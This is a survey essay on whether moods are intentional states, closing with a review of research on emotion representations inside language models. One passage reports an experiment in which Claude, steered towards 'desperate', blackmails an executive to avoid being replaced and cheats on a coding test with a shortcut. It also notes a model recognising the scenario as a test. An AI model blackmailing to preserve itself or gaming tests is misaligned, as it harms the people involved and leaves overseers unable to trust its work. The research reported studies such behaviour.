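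Generic sentences vary in how many exceptions they allow. We accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although the vast majority of mosquitoes don't. If anxiety is more like this sentence than like "dogs bark", it could be appropriate on a day when very few things are dangerous. That would suit a mood that prepares us for rare threats, but it would also make it hard to say when such a mood is mistaken.

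If good and bad moods are both about things, something else has to distinguish them. Kriegel looks for it in *how* a state represents its object, and he sets out the general idea for emotions in *Reductive Representationalism and Emotional Phenomenology*. Suppose two friends come across a dog, and one feels affection for it while the other is afraid of it. Both experiences are about the dog, but they feel very different. An intentionalist would say that one friend represents the dog as lovable and the other represents it as dangerous. Kriegel replies that the frightened friend fears the dog, not its dangerousness, since the dog is what could bite. In his view, danger belongs to the attitude of fear, not to its content. To fear a dog is to "represent-as-dangerous" the dog, roughly as to believe something is to represent it as true.

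The argument is hasty. Someone who believes that the dog is brown has a belief about the dog, and brownness is part of what he believes, but his belief isn't also about brownness. Dangerousness could be part of the content of fear in the same way. Even so, Kriegel's proposal has an advantage for moods, because elation and gloom could share a content and differ only in attitude. Grzankowski and Textor sum up a good mood on his theory as "Things, Hooray!", and a bad mood would presumably be "Things, Boo!"

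If that is right, Brentano's thesis can still be true but intentionalism is false, because two states with the same content would feel completely different. Kriegel accepts this consequence for emotions. He distinguishes *pure* representationalism, on which only what a state represents matters to how it feels, from an *impure* kind, on which the way it represents also matters. He argues against the pure kind, which Dretske and Tye defended.

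The main difficulty is again the case of the man who shouts that he hates people. His hatred is generic, since he would make an exception for his mother, but it is an emotion rather than a mood. Kriegel replies that moods and emotions never represent their objects in quite the same way. The difference between them then depends entirely on the attitude, so he would have to describe the attitude that belongs to moods without simply calling it the attitude we have when we are in a mood.

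### Can a mood be fitting if it represents nothing?

All four theories start by choosing an object for moods and then try to show that it explains how moods behave. As Végh, in *Why Would Moods Be Intentional?*, observed at a conference in 2025, success would show only that moods *can* be intentional, not that they have to be. She suggests a more direct argument:

1. We can sensibly assess moods as fitting or unfitting.
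2. We can do this only if moods represent things as being some way, because we are comparing how things appear to us with how they are.
3. So moods represent something and are intentional.

Many philosophers would reject the first premise. Ronald de Sousa, whose 1987 book did much to persuade philosophers that emotions can be rational, thought that moods have no objects and that it makes no sense to call them rational or irrational. But ordinary judgements about moods support Végh. Kos points out that gloom seems more appropriate than cheerfulness after tragic news about a friend. If a woman gets a job she worked hard for but stays melancholy all day, her friends will wonder what is wrong.

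*The puzzle of mood rationality* presents the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true: moods are not directed at anything, only states directed at something can be rational, and moods can be rational. Hatzimoysis (2019) similarly argues in *In Search for the Rationality of Moods* that we assess an affective state by how it relates to what it is about, so if moods are about nothing, it is hard to see how we could assess them. He then raises problems for three ways of treating moods as intentional, and thinks that these problems together make the idea implausible.

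Mitchell tries to preserve both the intentionality and the rationality of moods. He argues that we experience some moods as intelligible responses to how the world appears to us. In Kos's illustration, a man whose relationship has ended feels miserable, his life appears empty to him, and he responds with despair. Kos objects that this makes it too easy for a mood to be appropriate. A student who feels stressed before an exam may find her surroundings threatening and respond with anxiety, although she believes that the exam will be easy. Her anxiety matches how things appear to her, but a friend can still tell her to calm down because she will do well. Mitchell explains why such moods make sense to the person who has them, but the friend is questioning whether things are as they appear.

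The second premise is open to doubt too. Kos adopts Tatyana Kostochka's proposal that a mood is appropriate when a rationally formed belief causes it. By this test, Martin's good mood after comparing exam answers is appropriate, even if it is not about anything. Kos adds that a mood can be rational because of what it leads us to do. Arthur wakes on a cold, wet morning and isn't sure whether to go to a difficult mathematics lecture. He is in a good mood, so he remembers useful lectures, whereas in a bad mood he would have remembered getting soaked and sitting through useless ones. He goes, which serves his aims as a student.

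Neither kind of assessment requires the mood to represent anything, but we may mean something else when we call a mood fitting. Arthur's good mood would be just as useful if he had every reason to be miserable. Now suppose a reliable colleague mistakenly tells a man that he has lost his job, and the man spends the day in gloom. His gloom passes Kostochka's test, because his belief was reasonable. When he learns the truth, he may well say that there was nothing to be gloomy about. That sounds like he is assessing the gloom against the facts, as Végh's argument requires. Kostochka could answer that only the man's belief was false, and that we are treating the belief's error as a fault in the mood.

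Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, goes further and argues that even emotions are not representational states, and that something other than accuracy makes them fitting. If so, Végh's second premise fails even for fear of a dog. One thing can at least fit another without representing it. Dark clothes, for example, suit a funeral but do not represent anyone as having died. The comparison is limited because custom decides what to wear to a funeral but does not make anxiety the right response to danger.

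The woman's case is useful here because it involves no belief that could be at fault. Suppose that coffee alone made her anxious, but she happens to be in danger today because someone is about to empty her bank account. On Kostochka's test, her mood isn't appropriate, because no rational belief caused it. If her mood represents a threat as likely, as Price and Tappolet hold, it is correct, but only by luck. Many people would probably hesitate over whether her anxiety fits her situation, so our ordinary judgements about fittingness may not be definite enough to support Végh's argument.

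Even a successful argument would leave open what kind of aboutness moods have. Végh equates representing something with being intentional, whereas *The puzzle of mood rationality* separates the two and explains the rationality of moods by what they represent. On the latter view, the sister could be right that the woman's anxiety is out of place even if the woman is right that it doesn't seem to be about anything.

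## The 2020s: moods as dispositions, as awareness of oneself, or as states with no feeling of their own

Several philosophers writing since 2020 have accepted the woman's claim that her anxiety has no object and tried to say what such a mood is. They disagree about whether it has a feeling of its own. It could refute intentionalism only if it does, because intentionalism is only about states that feel like something.

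### Superglue

John has drunk a lot of champagne and everything seems funny to him. Grzankowski and Textor explain this by saying that he is disposed to be amused by whatever he encounters, not that his mood is about everything. Similarly, superglue glues everything, but nobody thinks it represents the things it glues. "Everything" describes what can trigger the disposition, and the disposition itself is about nothing. If John sits still in a dark room, there may be nothing to trigger it.

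Ryle had already called moods tendencies. Grzankowski and Textor add an account of what a disposition is, which they find in the Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong. A glass is fragile if it has some property that makes it easily possible for the glass to break. They favour a similar formula for an angry mood:

*Someone is in an angry mood at time t exactly when they have, at t, some property P that makes it easily possible for them to feel anger or resentment at whatever they then encounter.*

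The anger this produces has objects, such as a latte that isn't frothy enough, but the mood itself was there before the latte and has no object. After the alarm clock, the coffee and the shower have all annoyed you, you will naturally conclude that everything is annoying. Grzankowski and Textor think this conclusion is an effect of the mood, and that their opponents have mistaken it for the mood's content.

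Other philosophers say that moods dispose us to notice or believe certain things. Grzankowski and Textor think emotions come first, so you notice the flaws in your coffee because you are ready to be angry about them. For anxiety, the order may be reversed if Mathews and MacLeod were right that the bias towards threats begins before conscious attention. In *A Little Mood Music*, Kostochka treats patterns of attention as part of the mood itself, and argues that music can therefore have moods by having a similar structure.

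The theory is also meant to explain why Shand's ill-tempered man looks for things to be angry about. Grzankowski and Textor compare him to someone who is inclined to look for watches to repair partly because he can repair them. But people look for chances to use a skill because they enjoy it or profit from it, and fragility, which is also a disposition, doesn't make a glass look for things that could break it. Shand himself thought the man wants something to justify his anger. That seems more plausible, but it suggests that he already feels something that needs justifying.

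### Bad characters and illnesses

The formula is too broad, as Grzankowski and Textor admit. Tony responds with anger to almost anything because he has a spiteful character, and Harriet does the same because of an illness. Both satisfy the formula, but Grzankowski and Textor say that neither is in a bad mood.

They leave the problem open, but suspect that the answer lies in how moods come and go. We move in and out of moods quickly, and a hot chocolate may be enough to end a grumpy one, whereas Ebenezer Scrooge took much more to change. This answer handles Tony's case, but illnesses can come and go too. If a fever makes Harriet snap at people for an afternoon, it seems natural to say that the fever has put her in a bad mood.

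Tony may instead lack a feeling. On a quiet morning he could be comfortable, even though he will get angry at the first person who speaks to him. Someone who wakes in a bad mood already feels bad. Grzankowski and Textor agree that moods have a feeling of their own, so they could add it to the formula. But then being disposed to anger would be only part of being in an angry mood.

### Can a disposition feel like anything?

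Many philosophers reject the dispositional theory because they think dispositions don't feel like anything. *Emotions Emotional Dispositions*, a chapter of an old psychology textbook, gives the example of a cat that dislikes a child who pulls its tail. The dislike is a disposition, and it persists even when the cat isn't feeling it. A mood, by contrast, is "an actual affection of consciousness". Tappolet raised the same objection in 2018, writing that a disposition to have emotions is "simply not something that in itself feels a certain way". On her view, you can feel only the emotions that the disposition produces.

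Grzankowski and Textor ask you to imagine twisting the lid of a jam jar as hard as you can. The lid doesn't move, but your hand is disposed to turn clockwise and would do so at once if the lid gave way. The tension in your hand also feels a certain way. You are feeling the state of your arm and hand that makes the hand turn so easily, and they accept that it would be a mistake to say that the disposition as such has a feel. In the same way, the property P that makes a man easy to anger may feel like something before anyone has angered him. People say they woke up feeling wound up, or as if they could explode.

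*Dormant and Active Emotional States* (2022) connects feeling and disposition differently, describing someone overcome with anger as being in an *active* dispositional state, one that is in the process of showing itself. This account fits a man who is shouting, but it is less helpful for someone who feels wound up before anything has triggered the disposition.

The jam jar example shows that one state can both feel like something and dispose us to act. It also shifts the dispute to whether P is about anything. Crane would say that the tension is directed at your hand. In Grzankowski and Textor's other example, seeing something bright red feels a certain way and disposes you to believe that something red is there, and that experience plainly has content. Nothing in their formula prevents P from having content too. P might represent offences as likely, as Price's theory would suggest. Grzankowski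 and Textor reject such proposals one by one, but for reasons unrelated to the formula. So moods could be dispositions even if Brentano was right.

Kriegel put another objection to them in correspondence. A philosopher's zombie, a creature that works just as we do but has no experiences, could have the disposition but not the mood, so the two must differ. Grzankowski and Textor answer that a zombie could equally have any representation that an intentionalist identifies with the mood, so the argument would also count against intentionalism. This is a fair answer to an intentionalist, but it wouldn't trouble someone who thinks that a mood is a bare feel.

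Sleep raises a more ordinary version of the problem. If a low mood lasts for weeks, it presumably feels like nothing during sleep. Grzankowski and Textor could use this against Kriegel, since it would mean that someone can be in a mood without feeling anything. But it would also mean that a mood is not itself a feeling, even if it usually has one.

Pineda Oliva (2025), in *A Deflationary View of Moods as Self-Sustained Emotional Residues*, argues that moods are residues of emotions, so we don't need a separate kind of state to explain them. Some emotions have inertia. After the emotional response ends, a residue keeps some of its characteristics, and the slightest trigger can turn it into a full emotion of the same kind. A man who was furious in traffic may still be somewhat angry when he gets to work, and become furious again when the printer jams. This view revives an idea of Goldie's,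 and it easily explains why an angry mood feels like anger. It is less convincing for John's champagne mood, or for anxiety that comes from coffee, unless the drink first caused an emotion that left the residue.

### From the object to the subject

Most of these arguments concern something moods lack, but Giustina (2023), in *Moods and the Salience of Subjectivity*, draws attention to something they have. When she is elated, she feels full of energy and joy, but the chair and the cup in front of her don't look full of them. When a light gets brighter, the light becomes more prominent in your experience, but when your elation grows, you and how you feel become more prominent. A change in what you see must also change your visual experience, whereas you can stay serene whatever you are looking at.

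Some of what people say about their moods suggests that moods are about the world. Cassaghi discusses figures from Davitz's 1969 study, in which 66% of participants said that in cheerfulness and contentment the world seems basically good and beautiful, and 62% associated serenity with being at peace with the world. Giustina can say that these people were describing thoughts and perceptions that their moods had caused. But an opponent could equally say that moods are about the world and merely cause us to dwell on ourselves.

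For Giustina, the mood lies in how a person is aware of herself and her experiences, not in what she represents about them. Saying that anxiety represents *me* as under threat would not fully explain Giustina's observation, because the insurance analyst could learn that she is at risk herself and still be calm.

She develops this in *Moods as Ways of Inner Awareness*. She assumes, as Brentano did, that when you see, hear or think something, you are also aware in the background of seeing, hearing or thinking it. This background awareness is called *inner awareness*, and on her view a mood is a way of having it. To be elated or anxious is to be aware of each of your experiences in an elated or anxious way.

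On this account, a mood is not an additional experience. Giustina gives the example of looking at a screen, hearing the air conditioning and feeling a sore throat while she writes. Having these experiences together affects what her life is like at that moment, but their togetherness is not a fourth experience, and it would make no sense to ask what it represents. She thinks it makes no sense to ask what elation represents either.

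She can easily conceive of a mind whose only experience is hearing a hum, but finds it much harder to conceive of one whose only experience is anxiety, because the anxiety would have nothing to colour. Oreffo had imagined someone's senses fading until only her anxiety was left, and saw no difficulty in it. The two views may conflict less than they seem to, because a person without any senses could still have thoughts for her anxiety to colour.

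Giustina's theory handles some of the earlier cases well. The new father's elation can deepen while his daughter looks the same to him, because the elation doesn't concern how she looks. Gallegos could find the flowers in his garden beautiful and still be anxiously aware of seeing them. But because the theory allows no exceptions, it implies that someone in a silly mood who sees a report about a war must be aware of his own horror in a silly way, and that doesn't sound like what happens.

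Bordini objected that inner awareness stays in the background, whereas a mood can take over our attention. Giustina replied with the example of looking at a drawing of a dog while a red lamp shines on the paper. You can notice the red by shifting your attention from the dog to the drawing itself, without looking up at the lamp. Similarly, we notice a mood by attending to our experiences, without having to attend to our awareness of them.

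If Giustina is right, two people could see, hear and think exactly the same things, one gloomily and the other cheerfully. Their experiences would represent the world in the same way, but they would feel very different. That would be a problem for Dretske and Tye, but not for everyone who explains feelings by representation. Giustina leaves open whether inner awareness is itself a representation of one's experiences. If it is, a mood could be a *manner* of representing them, much as Kriegel takes it to be a manner of representing things in general.

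The weak point of her theory is its starting assumption that we have inner awareness. Dretske, Tye and Harman, the intentionalists whose views the theory most threatens, all deny this.

### Anxiety that feels like nothing

The usual argument from moods is that they feel like something and have no content, so intentionalism is false. Cassaghi turns it around:

1. Any state that feels like something has content.
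2. Moods have no content.
3. So moods don't feel like anything.

He claims that intentionalists would do better to accept this conclusion than to keep looking for an object, though he doesn't expect it to convert anyone to intentionalism. Before him, only Lormand (1996) had explicitly denied that moods have a feeling of their own.

Cassaghi's first evidence that moods have no content comes from how we explain people's actions. Suppose Benny ran out of a room into the corridor. "Because she believed" and "because she feared" are incomplete explanations, but "because she was anxious" is complete. This resembles Searle's test, and an intentionalist could again reply that the anxiety has an object that the sentence leaves out. Cassaghi therefore tries adding the object. If Benny ran because her total environment seemed dangerous, her behaviour makes no sense, since the corridor is part of that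 environment too.

This is a neat objection to Mitchell's theory, but it is weaker against Broad's suggestion that a mood concerns one's present surroundings, because Benny can leave those. "Because she was anxious" may also be less complete than it looks, since it doesn't explain why she ran out instead of locking the door.

Rossi describes a woman who feels anxious alone in the street late at night and decides to call a taxi. He thinks she learns from her mood that something is wrong. Cassaghi replies that she may only want to get rid of an unpleasant mood. But a mood with no feeling of its own can't be unpleasant, so he should say she wants to get rid of the unpleasant emotions it causes.

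His second piece of evidence is that people who examine their moods report no object. An intentionalist might reply that these moods are about the world, which people overlook because they don't pick out anything in it. Cassaghi answers that someone can believe the world is infinite without picking out its parts and still know what her belief is about. Someone who hallucinates a shapeless blob will likewise say she is experiencing *something*.

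He then has to explain why people say "I feel low". Like Sizer, he thinks of a mood as a functional state, and he stresses that it produces emotions. When you are anxious and see a dog, you feel some fear of the dog, along with worries about next week and perhaps anger at a passer-by. You can't attend fully to all of these emotions. You notice their bodily side at the edge of your attention, but not what each one is about, so they seem to be a single feeling without an object, which you attribute to your mood. The mood itself controls how many emotions you have. If the father's elation deepens, it is because he is having more of them.

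One might object that nobody can be wrong about whether a mood feels like something, just as nobody can seem to be in pain without being in pain. Cassaghi replies that every intentionalist has to say that introspection is mistaken about something, because people say both that moods have a feel and that they have no object. The mistake he attributes to people is also limited, since those who say they feel low really do feel something and are wrong only about which state the feeling belongs to.

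This explanation fits poorly with his second piece of evidence. If inattention can hide the dog from someone who is afraid of it, perhaps it can also hide the object of a mood. Cassaghi would answer that you can find the dog by paying attention. When a strange noise catches your attention, you realise you are afraid of it, whereas no amount of attention reveals what a mood is about.

But that makes the unease of the woman in bed hard for Cassaghi to explain. She has gone over her day and found nothing to worry about, yet she feels uneasy. Cassaghi assumes that intentionalism is true, so he rules out emotions without objects. He therefore has to say that she is having small fears whose objects she missed when she went over her day.

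### Tense meetings

Some philosophers still look for an object. In *The Intentionality of Moods*, Niikawa contrasts feeling anxious in a strained meeting with waking up anxious and having no idea what the anxiety is about. The anxiety in the meeting seems to be directed at the meeting, and Niikawa thinks that neither the "no object" view nor the "everything" view can explain this. This partly motivates Niikawa and Fernandez Velasco's atmosphere theory.

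*Atmospheres, Environments, and Affects* lists standard examples of atmospheres: the joy of a lively party, the shadiness of a run-down alley and the poignancy of Venice. In *What are atmospheres?*, Fernandez Velasco and Niikawa (2025) hold that an atmosphere is neither wholly objective nor wholly subjective. They analyse it in terms of what a person and her surroundings have the potential to do together. On this view, a meeting is presumably tense partly because the next remark could easily start a quarrel.

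Grzankowski and Textor would probably call anxiety about a meeting an emotion. But both theories explain moods by what could easily happen. They differ over whether this potential lies in the person or in the relation between the person and the place.

*The puzzle of mood rationality* takes the middle position that moods represent without being intentional, and supports it with "valuationist" work in affective neuroscience. An intentionalist would need more than this evidence, because the content a scientist attributes to the woman's brain might have nothing to do with how she feels.

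### Alone in a dark room

Suppose that a man has slept badly and sits in a foul mood in a dark, quiet room. Nothing has annoyed him yet. The accounts differ about what is in the room with him:

| Account | What is present | Does it feel like anything? | Is it about anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grzankowski and Textor | A property that makes him easy to anger | Yes | No |
| Giustina | An irritable way of being aware of his experiences | Yes | Not about the world |
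| Cassaghi | A functional state that tends to produce anger | No | No |
| Niikawa and Fernandez Velasco | An experience of an atmosphere | Yes | Yes, the atmosphere |

If the man says that he feels terrible, Cassaghi has to identify some emotions that the man is feeling. This may not be difficult, because people who sit alone in the dark tend to think, and he could be brooding over yesterday. A better test would also require his mind to be empty, but he could hardly report on such a moment without starting to think about it.

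On Giustina's view, he must be experiencing something, even if it is only his own breathing. If that experience stopped too, she would expect the mood to stop with it, while Grzankowski and Textor would say that he was still in a bad mood as long as he was still easy to anger. The atmosphere theory again faces the problem that he may have brought the mood with him from another room.

In a dark, quiet room, the man also has little to feel except his body, so Tye's first proposal might still explain his mood. What Grzankowski and Textor call feeling wound up might be an awareness of tired eyes and tight shoulders, and an intentionalist could say that this awareness has content. But someone resting there after a long walk could, like Mendelovici's runner, notice the same things in his body and feel contented.

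## Since 2023: what has been found of emotion and mood inside language models

Language models, like people, report feeling anxious or delighted. We have less reason to trust the models' reports, but researchers can read and change any number inside a model, while nobody can inspect the state that makes a person in a foul mood say he feels terrible. Since 2023, several groups have used this access to look for emotions in models, and some of their results bear on whether a model has anything as lasting and widespread as a mood.

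A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on a vast amount of human writing, then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. For each token, the model computes new *activations*, which are long lists of numbers, in a series of steps called layers. It can also look up stored results from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention.

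Suppose a user tells a model a sad story and then asks about train times. The model's activations might reflect sadness only while it is relevant to the text, which would make the state local. The state would be global, like the woman's anxiety, if the activations stayed changed while the model answered the question about trains and affected how it answered.

Researchers look for either kind with probes and steering vectors. In a toy model whose activation at each token is just three numbers, the activations might average (2, 1, 5) over many sad stories and (1, 1, 3) over stories of all kinds. The difference, (1, 0, 2), is a vector for sadness. To use it as a *probe*, researchers multiply it number by number with the activation at some token and add up the results. An activation of (3, 4, 1) gives 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 5, and higher totals suggest sadder text. To use it as a *steering vector*,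 they add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Real models have thousands of numbers per token, and some probes use more complicated formulas. A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, so steering is better evidence that a pattern affects the model's output.

### Anxiety questionnaires

The earliest of these studies relied on what models wrote. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), researchers asked models to rate statements from a human anxiety questionnaire, such as "I feel agonized over my problems". The models' anxiety scores changed predictably when a description of something that causes anxiety came before the questionnaire.

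Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a 20-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. In people, 45 or more counts as high anxiety. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 with no added text, 67.8 after a story about a traumatic event, such as a car accident or an ambush, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the story. Neutral texts used in place of the stories raised the score less, and neutral texts used in place of the exercises lowered it less.

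Ben-Zion and colleagues sent each of the 20 items as a separate request, with the story attached every time. Nothing carried over between requests, so these totals don't track a single mood as it sets in and then eases. The score of 67.8 is the sum of 20 fresh responses to the same story, and it reflects a local effect of text that was still in the model's input. The effect may be fairly broad, since they cite earlier findings that such text also makes models' social biases worse. But the University of Zurich, where several of the researchers work, notes that it is not yet known how the effect develops in longer conversations.

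The answers may not describe the model. Ben-Zion and colleagues based the stories on a first-person account of trauma, and a program that continues texts might rate "I am tense" as the narrator would. They use the term "state anxiety" only as a metaphor.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, raises a similar worry about a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues, who showed 56 models pairs of conversations, written as if the model had taken part, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". The answers were fairly consistent. In 12 of the models, a probe of the activations before the question predicted the answers with 82.9% accuracy, almost as well as a formula fitted to the answers themselves. But the question assumes that a model can be happy or sad, which may prompt it to play the part of someone who can. The study does concern whole conversations rather than single phrases, but a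 judgement about a finished conversation is different from a state that affects the conversation as it happens.

### How Anthropic found 171 emotion vectors

The most detailed study comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) listed 171 emotion words, including "anxious", "elated", "gloomy" and "irritated". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 stories in all, without using the word or its direct synonyms. They then averaged the model's activations for each emotion's stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral dialogues.

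The topics included an eviction notice and a delayed flight, so most of the anxious characters presumably had something to be anxious about. The method therefore gives no separate vector for anxiety without an object.

The vectors respond to more than a speaker's stated feelings. In one test, a user says he feels great because he took Tylenol and his pain is gone. When the dose is 8,000 mg instead of 1,000 mg, the "terrified" reading is higher in the later layers, although the user sounds just as pleased.

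*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions what the probes show. It reports that much simpler word vectors, which represent a word the same way wherever it occurs, can also identify the emotion in a text, even on new topics. Removing every comment that contains the emotion word or a synonym lowers the scores by only about one point. A story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and now faces arrest contains many words that often occur near "desperate", so a probe may be detecting only the story's vocabulary. This objection applies less to the Tylenol test, where only one digit changes, and it does not explain the effects of steering.

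### From one word to the next

Sofroniew and colleagues call the emotion vectors "locally scoped" because they track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point or just ahead. In one conversation, the "calm" vector was almost inactive during a user's excited message and active during the assistant's measured reply. In another test, readings at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to readings at the marker that opens the assistant's turn (a correlation of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match). The readings at the marker closely matched the emotional tone of the reply that followed (0.87).

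Some emotion carries over from one part of a prompt to the next. In one pair of prompts, a user says either that her marriage has been going really well lately or that it has been really hard, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" reading during the party description was lower when the marriage had been hard. But trouble in a marriage is relevant to an anniversary party, so this result doesn't establish a global state. For that, the difference would also have to appear in something unrelated, such as a question about trains.

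The researchers also searched directly for a lasting state. They created dialogues in which a preamble described a character's emotion, and the character then expressed it, hid it or talked about something else. They trained a new probe to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time. The probe was right 71% to 83% of the time in four of the five kinds of dialogue, but 39% when the character discussed a neutral topic.

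The probe did not hold up on ordinary documents, which weakens the evidence for a global state. Its readings there were very low, and the passages that scored highest had little emotional content. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. They do not rule out a lasting state, but they think any such state either takes a form their probe could not read or is implicit in stored results that the model can look up when needed.

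A model could keep up a consistent tone by looking things up in this way. A shop assistant who reads a note saying "be cheerful" before serving each customer might seem to have been in a good mood all day. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that what looks like a steady emotion in Claude may be the repeated activation of similar concepts, and leave open whether the difference matters.

### Whose emotion is it?

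A conversation has at least two speakers, so an active "sad" vector does not by itself show that the assistant is sad. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant had different emotions, and looked for a separate vector for each. They found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other speaker. The same sets applied to both the human and the assistant, and barely changed when the researchers replaced the two with "Person 1" and "Person 2".

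The study found no emotion representation specific to the assistant, although the researchers say they may have missed one. They think the model learned these vectors from human writing, where predicting what a character will do next often requires tracking how the character feels. On this view, the assistant is one more character. Williams adds that the vectors may work more like beliefs about what various characters feel than like the model's own emotions.

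### Steering towards desperation

Steering shows that the vectors influence what Claude does. In one experiment, Claude plays an email assistant called Alex, who learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, Claude has to write a program that adds up lists of numbers, but one of the program's tests requires an impossible speed. Claude can admit that the speed is impossible, or cheat with a shortcut that works only on the kinds of list used in the tests. The steering changes below were about 5% of the typical size of the activations.

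| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version shows too many signs of recognising the scenario as a test and never blackmails in it. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant. Steering towards desperation made Claude cheat more often on the adding task, even with no visible sign of emotion in its reasoning.

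In the blackmail test, the researchers added the vector throughout, whatever Claude was reading or writing. This imposed a global state from outside, much as Fried and colleagues caused amusement in a girl by stimulating her brain. The test shows what such a state would do, but it doesn't show that one normally occurs.

In a separate experiment, the researchers steered only the words that described certain activities, then asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities. They scored its preferences with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. This local change was enough to affect what Claude chose. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. For comparison, without steering, being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

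Without steering, the "desperate" vector rose during one attempt at the adding task as the tests kept failing, and fell once the shortcut had passed. A local response would explain what looks like growing frustration, because each failure was still in the text and the sharpest change came when Claude began to consider the shortcut.

The most global change in the study came from the training that turned the model into an assistant. After this training, the model had higher readings for "brooding", "gloomy" and "vulnerable" just before it replied, and lower ones for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were much the same for neutral and distressing questions (a correlation of 0.90). But they are fixed by training and do not come and go during a conversation, so in Shand's terms they are closer to a temper than to a mood.

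### Pleasant and unpleasant, calm and excited

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales: *valence*, from unpleasant to pleasant, and *arousal*, from calm to excited. Similar scales appear in language models. The 171 vectors differed from one another mainly along a scale that correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81), and next along one that correlated with ratings of arousal (0.66). *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, by van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, reports similar correlations with valence (0.76 and 0.83) in two smaller models that anyone can download.

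The exact shape of the arrangement is less clear. *Valence–Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derived vectors from 211,000 texts and found that the emotions formed a circle. Positions along its two scales also agreed with human ratings of 44,000 words. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) instead found a V, with neutral text at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the arms. The arrangement matched human ratings in 36 of the 42 layers of one model and 17 of the 32 layers of another.

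None of this shows that a model is in a state of either kind, local or global. The arrangement shows which emotion concepts the model represents as similar, but not which emotional state, if any, it is in. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by the arrangement, because they expected even simple word vectors to show something like it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concludes that the strongest evidence in the field as a whole concerns emotion concepts, "not complete artificial emotions".

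### Hundreds of tokens later

Some effects last longer than a phrase. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) gave two small models messages that expressed one of six emotions or none, and tried to identify the emotion in each message from the model's activations during its reply. Traces remained detectable up to 400 tokens into the reply, or roughly 300 words. Traces of anger and fear lasted longest, while those of joy and surprise faded quickly.

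However, the probe was identifying the *user's* emotion. A reply to an angry customer usually stays soothing to the end, whereas a reply to good news may open with "I'm glad to hear that!" and move on, which is roughly how Zhang and Zhong explain the difference. The original message also stays in the input throughout. The result shows that the tone of an exchange can last through a long reply, but the exchange is still about whatever made the user angry. The experiment stopped after one reply, so it could not show whether the tone would continue after a change of subject.

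A single instruction, "You are very emotional", had a wider effect on one of the models Zhang and Zhong tested. The model then gave a sad reply to 95% of sad messages, up from 56%, but it also gave sad replies to many other messages. Only 15% of its sad replies now answered sad messages, compared with about half before. The effect was global in the model's writing, similar to the way a mood spreads over what a person meets. But the experiment does not show that anything inside the model stayed sad, because the instruction was in the input every time and Zhang and Zhong classified the replies in this experiment, not the activations.

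Tone can also drift over a conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compares emotion scores early and late in multi-turn conversations. The score for neutrality fell in four of six models, for example from 0.61 to 0.41 in Qwen 3.5. It rose in the other two, from 0.66 to 0.79 in Grok 4.1 and from 0.71 to 0.86 in Nemotron. Drift across a whole conversation need not come from a lasting state inside any model. A model responding only to the words so far could produce it, for example by making each reply slightly warmer than the last.

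Researchers can also build a lasting state into an agent, meaning a language model with other software around it. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a separate record of valence, arousal and dominance. The software updates this record during the conversation, much as Eldar and Niv's equation updates mood after each reward. The record has inertia, so the agent reacts late and recovers slowly. When the inertia was very high, the agent never recovered before the conversation ended, even though the speakers had made up. The record is a global state of the agent, but the researchers added it, and it is outside the language model.

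### A sense of how things are going

If mood is a record of surprises, it makes sense to look inside models for a signal of success and failure. Williams describes a 2026 experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small model to find its way through a text maze. One symbol in the maze brought a reward and another a penalty. The model's activations on reaching the two symbols were nearly opposite, which gave a single scale from bad to good.

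The same scale distinguished right from wrong answers to mathematics problems. Steering towards the bad end made the model express doubt about its answers, refuse more requests and keep interrupting its own reasoning. Steering had the same effects on copies that had not been trained on the maze, so Han and colleagues think the scale existed before the maze training. They interpret the scale as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals.

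The signal is general in the sense that it appears in unrelated tasks. But Han and colleagues measured it when the model reached a symbol or had just been told that an answer was right or wrong, and a signal can appear in many tasks without reflecting earlier results. To resemble mood on Eldar and Niv's account, it would have to build up over several successes or failures and then affect how the model treated the next result.

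### Does emotion reorganise anything?

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, assess the Anthropic study against two things that emotions do in people, one of which is to interpret situations. They think Claude does something like this when it picks up the emotional significance of a conversation. But they doubt that a consistent vector for fear is a state of fear, since brain studies find that the same emotion produces different patterns in different people and situations. To them, the vectors look more like representations of what emotion words mean.

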